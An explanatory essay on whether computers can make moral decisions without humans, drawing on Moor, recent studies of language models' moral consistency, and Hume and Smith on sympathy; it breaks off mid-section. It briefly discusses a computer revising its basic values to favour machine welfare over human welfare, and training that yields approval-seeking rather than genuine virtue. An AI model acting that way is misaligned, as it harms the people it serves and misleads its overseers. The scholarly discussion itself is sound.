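# Could computers make moral decisions independently of humans? Three objections, and what machine sympathy would change

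## What the question asks

Machine ethics, a field shared by philosophy and computer science, studies whether machines can make moral decisions and whether people should let them. The question is about half a century old. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James H. Moor (1979) raised the possibility that computers would become "full-fledged decision makers on important matters involving human welfare". His clearest example of a machine that could make decisions was a checkers program, but software now helps decide which patient receives a donated liver.

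A moral decision is a choice that someone makes by weighing what is right or wrong, or whose good matters and how much. High stakes alone do not make a decision moral in this sense. A program that calculates a safe dose of a drug can kill a patient if it makes an error, but it does not weigh one person's good against another's. If there is only enough of the drug for one of two patients, a program that decides who gets it has to weigh one patient's good against the other's, unless somebody has already done so.

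### The last intensive-care bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed at night and two patients, A and B, who need it. The staff cannot reach a doctor, and a computer must decide which patient gets the bed.

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with the bed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| B | 50% | 90% | 40 points |

Someone who wants as many survivors as possible will choose A. If A gets the bed, the average number of survivors is 1.2 (0.7 for A plus 0.5 for B), and if B gets it, the average is 1.1. A is also sicker and so has the stronger claim based on need. But B is more likely to leave the hospital alive, so someone who thinks a scarce bed should go to the patient most likely to recover with it will choose B. The percentages alone cannot be used to decide which of these considerations should take priority.

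The case omits details that could reverse the answer. Suppose that, if they survived, A could expect to live five more years and B fifty. The bed would then be worth two and a half expected years to A and twenty to B, so B would get "the greatest benefit". Even choosing the unit for measuring benefit involves a moral decision.

Britain's health service has had to make this kind of choice about livers. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes three goals that the service considered for its national scheme: treating the sickest first, giving each liver to whoever should live longest with it, and giving it to whoever would gain the most extra life from it. The charity says these goals "would each pick a different person", although need and gain agree in the case of A and B. The service chose gain. An algorithm scores patients using estimates of their chances of being alive in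 five years with and without the transplant, and the service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score.

A committee chose the scheme's goal, and a surgeon decides whether to accept each offer. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which leaves that decision to the surgeon, a hospital can accept such an offer only for the patient it names. Surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers offered in this way to named patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, according to the agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Without the surgeon, the scheme would begin to resemble the hospital at night.

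### What it is to make a decision

One might object that the hospital computer only computes and doesn't decide anything. Moor answered this objection by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means arriving at a decision, as when an audience member picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the possible courses of action, comparing them, and choosing one on that basis. A coin toss could decide between A and B in the narrow sense. The sceptic claims that a computer, however elaborate, can never decide in more than this narrow sense.

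Moor countered this with A. L. Samuel's checkers program. No machine could have followed every line of play (Samuel put the number of possible choices at about 10<sup>40</sup>), so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found there. It used a polynomial, a formula in which each term stood for some feature of the board. Over many games, some against itself, the program adjusted the weights of the terms and tried out new ones, and it eventually beat a human champion. A person who chose moves like this, however slowly, would be making decisions in the broad sense, and Moor saw no reason to describe the computer differently. He also didn't think that decisions must be conscious, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated ones while thinking about something else. The example shows that a computer can make decisions, but checkers has no moral content, so it remains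 open whether a computer can make moral decisions.

Another reply is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor thought this confused the ability to decide with the power to decide, which comes from having the right position and authority. Only one person at a time has the power to make the decisions of a United States president, though many people may have the ability. Voters use the president to make those decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. Similarly, a hospital can give its computer power over the bed with a one-page policy, but the policy won't give the computer the ability to decide well. Moor also had a practical reason for insisting on the word "decision". He thought people who refuse to use it tend to underestimate how much control they are handing over.

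### Four senses of independence

"Independently of humans" can mean at least four things, and a machine may be independent in one sense but not in others.

In the weakest sense, a computer decides independently if no human acts at the moment of choice. The hospital computer does so because nobody is there to consult, but the liver algorithm does not, since a surgeon must accept each offer. This kind of independence requires little, since even a cash machine has it when it runs overnight without staff.

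A separate question is whether the machine forms the judgment itself or looks up an answer that people have stored in it. Suppose a hospital committee has ruled that the bed always goes to the patient with the larger gain. The computer then does a subtraction, and the committee has already done the moral weighing. Suppose instead that the committee has told the computer to care for the sickest and also to make good use of the bed, and has left it to work out which matters more for these two patients. The machine then does some of the weighing. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan define an artificial moral agent as one that makes ethical judgments on its own and acts on them in complex and novel situations, without human input at the time. Their definition combines this sense of independence with the weakest one. Most real systems would fall somewhere between the two versions of the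 hospital computer.

Independence can also mean that no human can override the machine. This depends more on the arrangements around a machine than on anything inside it. A simple time lock on a bank vault may be impossible to override, while a very sophisticated adviser may have no power at all. Moor considered the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override, and called it dubious. He argued that if computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers cause, and accident rates soared whenever people took back the wheel, there would be a persuasive moral case for locking people out. Humans may also have the authority to override a machine but no chance to use it in time. For example, a doctor with full authority to give B the bed may arrive at six in the morning, two hours after B has died.

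In the strongest sense of independence, the machine chooses its own basic values. The only limit Moor thought should apply everywhere was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. His examples were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. People judge everything else by these values and have no further standard for judging a change in them. A computer free to revise them might also promote the welfare of computers to the detriment of human welfare. Moor believed we would lose little by this ban, because people rarely change their basic goals.

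Moor's phrase "the priorities among them" may cover more than he supposed. To choose between A and B, a computer that forms its own judgment has to rank need against the good use of a bed, at least for tonight, which looks like setting a priority among values. We could keep Moor's line by distinguishing between applying people's values to a case they did not foresee and replacing those values for all cases. But a computer that settles a thousand such cases will have set a policy, even if no one asked it to.

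Where nothing stronger is specified, "independently" means only that no human chooses or approves the particular decision.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor returned to the subject in the 2000s with a classification that is still in use. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine checks that the money is in the account and pays out the right sum. It behaves as an honest teller would, although nothing in it represents honesty. Formosa and Ryan illustrate the difference with kettles. A kettle that can burn your hand is an impact agent, and one with a circuit-breaker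 that cuts the power in time is an implicit agent.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's examples are the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws of conduct before they act. In Moor's phrase, such an agent acts from ethics and not merely according to it. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about something. The standard example is a normal adult human.

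What kind of agent the hospital computer is depends on how its makers built it. If they wired it to give the bed to whoever arrived first, it is an implicit agent at most. If it represents need and benefit as considerations and works out which should prevail, it is an explicit agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the two kinds may sometimes differ only in degree.

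A machine moral agent is a machine that judges what is right in a situation and acts on that judgment, which makes it at least an explicit agent in Moor's terms. Moor recommended that researchers concentrate on explicit agents, which he considered sophisticated enough to be interesting but "not so sophisticated that they might never exist". An explicit agent can be limited to one domain. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because it judges that this will maximise happiness and that maximising happiness is right. They call its ethics simplistic but count it as an explicit agent within its domain, and they think engineers could already build a basic version.

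*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that Moor classifies possible moral agents without defining what a moral agent is. His classification is still discussed despite this gap. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

### Ability, permission and responsibility

Whether a machine can make moral decisions is a separate question from whether people should let it and whether it is responsible when it does. Much of the argument about machine ethics confuses these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists the last two separately: whether computers could be responsible, and which decisions, if any, people should not let computers make.

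Moor thought that whether computers can make decisions well is mostly a question for evidence, gathered separately for each kind of decision. But even if a computer can make a decision well, that doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to make it. A person could reasonably prefer to choose her own next meal even if a robot would choose competently. Moor also thought it might be right to use a less competent computer where the work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality. And where people have a bad record, as he thought they did in the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, a machine might do better at deciding whom to help first.

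In 1979 he held that computers are causally responsible for what they decide, but not morally or legally responsible, because they are not persons: "One cannot sue a computer." Responsibility stays with the people who gave the machine its power, and they must keep asking how its competence has been demonstrated and why it is better than a human for the task. Keshet (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about today's language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that people can evaluate the models' outputs by moral standards, but that responsibility requires an agent that owns its outputs as commitments, which the models do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes moral competence from moral agency, which it defines as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct.

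*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* proposes setting aside the dispute over what moral agency requires and asking how far people should admit machines to practices that normally assume responsible participants. This would put the question of permission first, but the other questions would remain. In the hospital case, B's family will still want to know whether the computer was fit to choose and who is responsible for its choice.

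### The three objections

Formosa and Ryan examine nine reasons against building machine moral agents. Three objections apply most directly to a machine that decides without a human.

One view is that only humans should make moral decisions, either because machines lack something that moral judgment needs or because a person must answer for the result. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist whom Moor was answering, argued in 1976 that computers should not be judges or psychiatrists, even if they sometimes reached correct decisions. More recently, *Why machines cannot be moral* argues that engineers could at best produce a "shallow simulacrum of ethics".

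Another objection is that a machine that judges for itself may reach conclusions that go against human interests, and it may have the power to act on them.

The remaining objection is that people could not understand the machine's reasoning, and so could not check, correct or contest it. Patients already make a milder version of this complaint about the liver scheme, whose formula is simple compared with the workings of a language model. *NLOS* (2025), a statement by PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, reports "huge anxiety and frustration" among patients who cannot understand or query their place in the ranking.

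People who raise these objections usually have in mind a machine to which A and B mean nothing. An objection that succeeds against such a machine may fail against one capable of sympathy, meaning one moved by another's good or harm.

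## Whether a computer can reach a moral judgment of its own

Suppose the hospital computer gives the bed to A and prints a paragraph explaining that A is sicker and stands to gain more. A sceptic may agree that the explanation is sensible but deny that the computer made a judgment. Some philosophers, such as Carissa Véliz, deny it because computers feel nothing. Other arguments, which don't depend on feeling, concern where the verdict came from, whether the computer could mean it, and whether a machine that learns from human opinion can learn what is right.

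### What the programmers put in

The oldest of these arguments is that a computer does only what its programmers told it to do. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, saying it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If this is true of every computer, the verdict about A and B belongs to whoever wrote the program, much as the opinions in a letter belong to its writer and not to the postal service.

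Some programs fit this description well. Moor discussed MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on which drug to give for a bacterial infection. It used more than 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion, and its makers took the criteria from human experts. Samuel's checkers program fits less well. Samuel wrote the procedure that adjusted its weights, but he didn't choose the final weights, and the program came to play better than he did. The makers of a language model control even less of the detail. They write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and they can't tell in advance what it will answer about A and B.

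One could reply that the programmers still choose the goal. Samuel's program found its own way of winning, but Samuel decided that it should try to win, and in ethics choosing the goal is much of the difficulty. Developers also choose which answers to reward in training, so perhaps a model's moral views are really theirs. But the same argument would apply to people, who get their first values from parents and teachers, partly through reward and punishment. Nobody concludes that a nurse's judgment about A and B is really her mother's. It is hers because she can apply what her mother taught her to a case her mother never considered, notice when two of the lessons conflict, and sometimes reject one. If a computer could do these things, the fact that its standards came from humans would be no reason to call its judgments someone else's.

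The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders offered a more exact test in 2004. They require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus, which is a narrower idea than deciding without human approval. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has a mind.

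Whether something meets the criteria depends on which of its features an observer considers. Floridi and Sanders call this choice the level of abstraction. A spectator who sees only the board would say that Samuel's program adapts, because after a hundred games it plays a different move in the same position. A programmer who reads the code sees it follow one fixed updating rule throughout. Similarly, an engineer who looks only at the weights of a language model on night duty will find no adaptation, because the weights stay the same from patient to patient. But if a nurse corrects the model at ten o'clock and the correction stays in the text it is working from, it may answer differently at eleven.

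These criteria clarify how a machine's behaviour can go beyond what a programmer specified, but they don't distinguish moral judgment from other behaviour of that kind. A heating system that learns a household's habits might well satisfy all of them, even though it could leave an elderly resident to freeze and doesn't treat the resident's cold as a reason to do anything. Moor would still class it as an ethical impact agent.

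### Commitments and dispositions

Keshet denies that language models treat anything as a reason. His conclusion concerns moral responsibility, but his argument, if sound, would also mean that a model's verdict about A and B is not its own. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
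3. An agent with these capacities has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither capacity.
5. So language models cannot be morally responsible.

Keshet calls the kind of thought he has in mind "intrinsic intentionality" and contrasts it with a thermometer reading. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A wrong reading is a malfunction, whereas someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake. Keshet puts language models with the thermometer. Training fits them to statistical regularities in text. To answer, a model computes a probability for each possible next word or word piece, and a sampling procedure picks one, often partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Keshet points out that randomness doesn't make an act anyone's own,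 even if the varying answers look like choices. He adds that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

He is right that randomness is not choice, but removing the randomness, which an operator can do by setting a model to pick the most probable word every time, would not settle the dispute. So the argument has to rest on the claim that the models are only statistical machinery. Moor answered a similar complaint about computer checkers by arguing that people can describe the same activity in several ways, and that a true description in terms of polynomials doesn't rule out a true description in terms of decisions. Similarly, a complete account of the cells in a nurse's brain would not include her reasons.

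Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he needs to explain which physical systems have it. He mainly suggests that words get their meaning from perception and action in the world, and he argues that models which also process images or sound still depend mostly on text. That dependence looks like a matter of degree, and engineers could change it. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that playing the role doesn't by itself make a state meaningful to the system that has it. He may be right, but this makes it hard to say what could ever count as evidence that a machine's states are meaningful to it.

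In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) draw on the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a full member of society needs two capacities, one for a conception of their own good and one for a sense of justice. Someone with a sense of justice can understand principles of justice, apply them, and be motivated by them rather than merely act in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system with no experience of any kind could in principle have a sense of justice.

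For Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, understanding the principles means knowing their content and the general beliefs that support them, which Rawls expected every citizen to learn. Applying them means, for example, working out whether a proposed policy would violate some group's basic liberties. An examiner could test either ability in a machine. Acting *from* the principles is harder, because it seems to involve a motive. But Rawls included this requirement to rule out people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's reading, the trouble with such people is that they will defect when circumstances change. Acting from a principle therefore means having a robust disposition to follow it, even when doing so goes against one's interests. Training might produce such a disposition in a machine, and this description does not mention experience.

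Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think the disposition would be easier to check in a machine than in a person. A researcher could put the same system in the majority in one vote and in the minority in another, and see whether its view of fair procedure changed. Nobody can rerun a person's life this way. Kant observed that people cannot be certain even of their own motives, so they think it unfair to demand that certainty of a machine.

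Reliable good conduct doesn't show that a system is acting from a principle. Among the mechanisms that might serve as a motive, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list software that monitors an agent and blocks any proposed action that breaks the rules. If a colleague grabs a cashier's arm whenever she tries to steal from the till, she reliably doesn't steal, but this doesn't make her honest. A system acts from a principle only if its restraint depends on its understanding of what the principle forbids. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar seem to want something like this too, since they suggest that researchers look inside models to find out whether the principles are what motivates them.

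The two papers take similar views of present systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that today's systems have a sense of justice, and they doubt that a language model by itself ever will, because the capacity has to persist over time and so needs memory and stable commitments. They would accept a commitment that holds under pressure, while Keshet requires a subject for whom the commitment means something. Keshet's standard may be the right one for blame. Whether a verdict about A and B was the computer's own judgment is a narrower question, and it seems enough that the patients' need and benefit produced the verdict and would do so again tomorrow if the facts were the same.

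### Learning what people say is right

Another argument starts from the gap between "is" and "ought", which David Hume described in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). No set of purely factual statements entails a statement about what anyone ought to do. A language model learns from text, which shows what people have said is right, and that is only a fact about people. So, the argument goes, the model can predict moral opinion but can never reach a moral conclusion. A model trained on the writings of a society that approved of slavery would have produced the answer that slavery was permissible, and this would have been an accurate prediction of local opinion.

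Hume's point is about logical inference, and it applies to people as well. A child also learns morality largely from what others say and do. She comes to accept some moral premises and then reasons from them, rather than deducing an "ought" from these facts. A computer can reason from moral premises too. If the committee tells it to care for the sickest, and A is the sickest, then it ought to care for A, other things being equal. Hume's gap doesn't block this inference, because one of the premises already contains an "ought".

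Besides verdicts, the text contains arguments, objections, and accounts of people changing their minds. Opponents of slavery often argued from principles that its defenders already professed, such as the equality of human beings before God. A system that could follow this kind of argument might reach a conclusion that most of its sources rejected. Whether that conclusion was a judgment or only a prediction of a different group's opinion would depend on what led the system to it. A system that only predicts opinion should change its answer when the audience changes, even if the facts of the case stay the same. Some models do behave this way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

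So the is-ought gap doesn't prevent a computer from making moral judgments, but it means that matching human opinion is weak evidence that a computer makes them well.

### Moor's empirical view of competence

Moor wanted evidence to settle how well computers decide because he thought people were too quick to settle it by argument. In 1979 he wrote that such evidence could be gathered, but that for most intellectual tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would match human beings. One limit set by logic is that no computer program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. But Moor noted that human beings seem to face the same limit, so it isn't evidence that people decide better.

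The evidence needed to judge a decision maker's competence depends on how clear the standards are. Betting on horses has clear standards because a horse either wins or loses, so a bettor with a long record of winners doesn't need to explain the choices. Grading essays has fuzzy standards. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so to judge her competence we have to look at her reasons for them. Moor thought computers could meet this kind of test too. MYCIN could explain why it asked for a piece of information and how it reached its conclusion, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

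Moor gave the same answer to Weizenbaum, who thought that even a computer's correct rulings would rest on grounds no human should accept. Moor replied that an outsider who lacks information may still be competent once someone supplies it, just as a visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there. If a computer supported its rulings with detailed precedents and an outstanding theory of justice, he saw no reason in principle to call it incompetent.

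The choice between A and B has fuzzy standards. If A survives, this doesn't prove that A should have had the bed, so a hospital would have to rely heavily on the computer's reasons. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules it had used, whereas a language model's explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. Moor held that if a computer performed well enough, we could infer that it was competent without examining how it works. Researchers now disagree about how much performance is good enough for systems trained on most of what people have written about ethics.

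### Rating the advice

Several studies have asked people to rate moral advice from AI. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the advice column "The Ethicist" for *The New York Times*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 900 participants rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

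Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, pointed out two weaknesses in this design. The raters were laypeople, who might miss flaws a specialist would notice, and some of the columns may have been in the model's training data. Their own comparison used the older GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that differences in style would matter less. Their raters were 100 online participants, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, and none knew who had written what.

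Raters' scores for the two sources on a seven-point scale of usefulness did not differ significantly. When raters had to pick the more useful piece of advice, they picked the AI's 57% of the time: 59.6% among online participants, 55.5% among experts and 51.3% among students. Of the three groups, only the online participants differed reliably from an even split. The expert group was far too small to show that specialists prefer the AI's advice, but its results don't support the idea that they recognize it as worse.

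It is less clear what the raters were responding to. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier study that compared GPT-4 with undergraduates, attributes the model's high ratings largely to its style. Meincke and colleagues' precaution reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. A balanced discussion also suits an advice column better than a hospital at night, where staff need a decision. Most importantly, a rater sees only the finished advice, so the ratings are good evidence that people find it useful but very little evidence of how the model arrived at it.

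### Performance and competence

In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues (2026), a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem": a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

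Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the co-authors, described to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, how researchers might test for the difference. Models' training data already includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so researchers need cases that aren't in it. They should also vary the details. It can matter morally that a lie to one's spouse is part of a surprise party, but not that it is told on a Tuesday, and a competent judge should respond only to the first detail. May doesn't think current systems are competent in this sense, though he allows future ones might be.

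Yu and colleagues looked for moral competence inside 14 versions of open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity while it processed short descriptions of wrongdoing. They then took the average activity for one kind of case, such as cruelty or disloyalty, and subtracted the average for other kinds, which gave them a direction in the model's internal space that stands for a moral concept. Adding this direction to a running model's activity shifted its moral answers predictably. This counts against the idea that the models only shuffle moral words, since something in them that tracks cruelty helps to cause their answers about it. Even so, a system that has moral concepts can still weigh them erratically.

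In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how language models weigh moral values. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each showing a violation of a different moral value (such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm), and asked which violation was worse. If a model ranks the values, its answers should be transitive, meaning that if it judges *x* at least as bad as *y*, and *y* at least as bad as *z*, it also judges *x* at least as bad as *z*. Otherwise, the violations can't be given numbers for badness that match its judgments. For example, if a model judges *x* worse than *y*, *y* worse than *z*, and *z* worse than *x*, and *u(x)* is the number for *x*, then the numbers would have to satisfy *u(x)* > *u(y)* > *u(z)* > *u(x)*, which is impossible.

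Because the models' answers are probabilistic, Wasson and colleagues used several versions of the test. The five models each faced 12 sets of choices, 60 in all. In 36 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's answers at least half the time on every pair. A ranking agreed at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers also checked whether a model might be drawing on several consistent rankings, as a person of two minds might, and the answers fitted this description in 13 sets.

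Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistency in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set from the model Grok, causing physical harm went from the worst of seven kinds of violation to the second least bad.

Averaging hides this kind of instability. Suppose a model picks *x* as worse with probability 0.9 when *x* comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so an analyst who sees only the average will conclude that the model ranks *x* as worse, even though its answer depends on the order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged across all the sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking much like that of most people. Earlier studies that reported stable, humanlike values in language models may have made this mistake.

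These results are limited because Wasson and colleagues read each answer from the first word the model would produce, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A model that can reason first may do better. People's moral choices also change with order and framing, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge, so a model shouldn't have to be perfectly consistent to count as a judge.

Libert and colleagues tested something closer to a decision. They placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs where each had to act or hold back. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and five levels of severity, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school. They treated neither choice as correct, and required only that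 rewording make no difference and that a model change its decision at most once as the harm grew. They also checked that models didn't decide almost at random or reject an option that everyone involved preferred. Each model went through 10,500 trials. None behaved coherently in all three scenarios, and in the worst case rewording alone changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points. That figure is extreme, not typical, but it means the model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, so it was not deciding on the basis of the leak.

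In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the pessimism about models' moral reasoning has gone too far. They reanalysed MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas with marking schemes in which philosophers listed what a good analysis should cover. Models had scored poorly when they wrote free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks, so they asked the models to write marking schemes too and measured how much of the philosophers' schemes these covered.

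| Model | Score for the model's free-form answer | Share covered by the model's marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify what matters in a case much better than their free-form answers suggest. The table supports this, but LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did and then wrote a much weaker analysis. This suggests that many models can identify the relevant considerations, but that organising them and reaching a conclusion is harder. Zhu and Lazar claim only partial support for models' ability to recommend an action that fits the reasons.

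Their finding is therefore compatible with the instability that the other studies found. A model can identify need and benefit as relevant to a choice between A and B and still choose based on the order of the names. The failures also don't show that no computer could do better. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* warns against concluding that a model lacks a capacity because it failed one test, or has it because it passed one, and against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet.

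A hospital could apply these tests to its own computer before giving it any power over who gets a bed. It could list B before A, reword the notes, and describe A's condition as gradually worse. A computer that weighs need against benefit might favour either patient at first, and might switch to A as A gets sicker. It should not switch back to B, or change its answer because B was listed first.

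## What sympathy is and what it would mean for a machine to have it

A hospital computer could pass all of these tests and still be indifferent to whether either patient lived. People who are uneasy about leaving moral decisions to machines are often worried about this indifference, and they think the machines lack sympathy. The classic accounts of sympathy come from David Hume and Adam Smith, eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers who disagreed about how it works.

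### From a sign to a passion

In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise*, Hume described sympathy as a process by which one person's feeling produces the same feeling in another. His account depends on a distinction between impressions and ideas. *Reasonable preferences*, Moore and Gottlieb's notes for a Stanford class, explains that impressions are strong perceptions, such as sensations and emotions, while ideas are the fainter copies used in remembering and imagining. Someone who burns a hand has an impression of pain, but when they remember it a week later, they have only an idea of it.

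Suppose a nurse looks in on patient B, who is frightened. On Hume's account, her sympathy develops in four steps:

1. She notices outward signs of fear in B's face and voice.
2. She infers the fear from these signs, which gives her an idea of it. At this point B's fear is just a fact about B, like B's age.
3. The idea becomes more vivid. The nurse's awareness of herself is always vivid, and whatever she relates to herself takes on some of this vividness. B is close by and resembles her, as all human beings resemble one another.
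4. Hume thought ideas and impressions differ only in force and vividness, so an idea that becomes vivid enough turns into an impression. The nurse now feels fear herself.

The process can also begin with the causes of a feeling. Hume wrote in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, that if he were present at a terrible operation, seeing the instruments and the heating irons would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began. Either way, the nurse has to infer what B feels, because "No passion of another discovers itself immediately to the mind."

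This account makes sympathy seem hard for a machine to have. Hume thought people can enter into each other's feelings because they can always find some parallel in themselves. A computer that had never been afraid would have no impression of fear to copy, so it couldn't even have an idea of fear in Hume's sense. It could still classify B as frightened and predict what B would do next.

### The common point of view

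Hume's mechanism makes us sympathise more with people who are nearby, familiar or similar to us. Hume saw that this raised a problem for his view that moral approval comes from sympathy, because approval doesn't vary in the same way. An English person sympathises more with the English than with the Chinese, but thinks the same good character equally good in either country.

Hume answered that people correct for their position when they judge. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. A man may feel more warmly towards a loyal servant than towards Marcus Brutus, the Roman whom Hume admired as a patriot, and still not rank the servant's character higher. He knows that Brutus would move him more if he were equally close to both. Hume thought people could hardly discuss anyone's character if each spoke only from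 their own position, so they adopt a common point of view. From there, they consider how a character affects the person who has it and the people who deal with that person, whoever they are.

The correction works better on judgments than on feelings. Hume admitted that people seldom love what is distant from them, even when they judge it fairly. He also noticed that sympathy can influence a judgment without leading to action. In his example, a person dislikes a badly designed house because he sympathises with its owner, but refuses to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. A computer with only this kind of sympathy might rate B's death as very bad and do nothing to prevent it.

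### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gave the imagination a larger role. If our brother is on the rack, we can't perceive what he suffers through our senses, so we have to imagine ourselves in his place, and we then feel a weaker version of what we think we would feel there. Smith therefore held that sympathy depends more on the other person's situation than on the emotion they display. When we see a man in a rage and don't know what provoked him, we tend to side with the people he is threatening. We pity someone who has lost his reason, even if he is laughing, and we pity the dead. Similarly, if A is unconscious, A has no fear for the nurse to catch, but she can still imagine what A stands to lose.

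Smith thought we judge other people by imagining ourselves in their situation and checking whether we can share their motives. To judge our own conduct, we have to imagine how a fair and impartial spectator would see it. We each divide ourselves into two people, one who judges and one who is judged. If her cousin and a stranger both need the bed, the nurse should weigh their claims as someone connected to neither would.

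How strongly a person feels is a poor guide here. Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China and a hundred million people. The man reflects sadly on the news and then sleeps soundly, but he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith attributed this restraint to "reason, principle, conscience", which he considered a stronger motive than the "feeble spark of benevolence".

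Smith also distinguished the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it. Someone who wanted only praise would pretend to be virtuous and hide their vices. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding answers that people approve of, and it is hard to tell from those answers which of the two dispositions the training has produced.

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, asks whether an AI could help people by acting as the spectator. It could draw on a much wider range of circumstances than anyone meets in a lifetime. But if it learned only from the society it was advising, it would share that society's biases and might amplify them. Tomczak adds that a spectator can't simply follow rules, because true sympathy requires an understanding of emotions, and he doesn't think present machine-learning models are capable of this. He proposes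 the AI as an additional check on a person's own judgment and leaves responsibility with the person.

### The torturer and the crying infant

Hume and Smith used one word for several things that are now usually kept apart.

A skilled torturer needs cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another being feels or wants. He has to know which threat will frighten a prisoner most and how much more pain the prisoner can bear. But he has no sympathy, because the prisoner's suffering gives him no motive to stop. If he is a sadist, the suffering motivates him to cause more. A sympathetic person is affected by what happens to someone else in a way that motivates him to seek their good.

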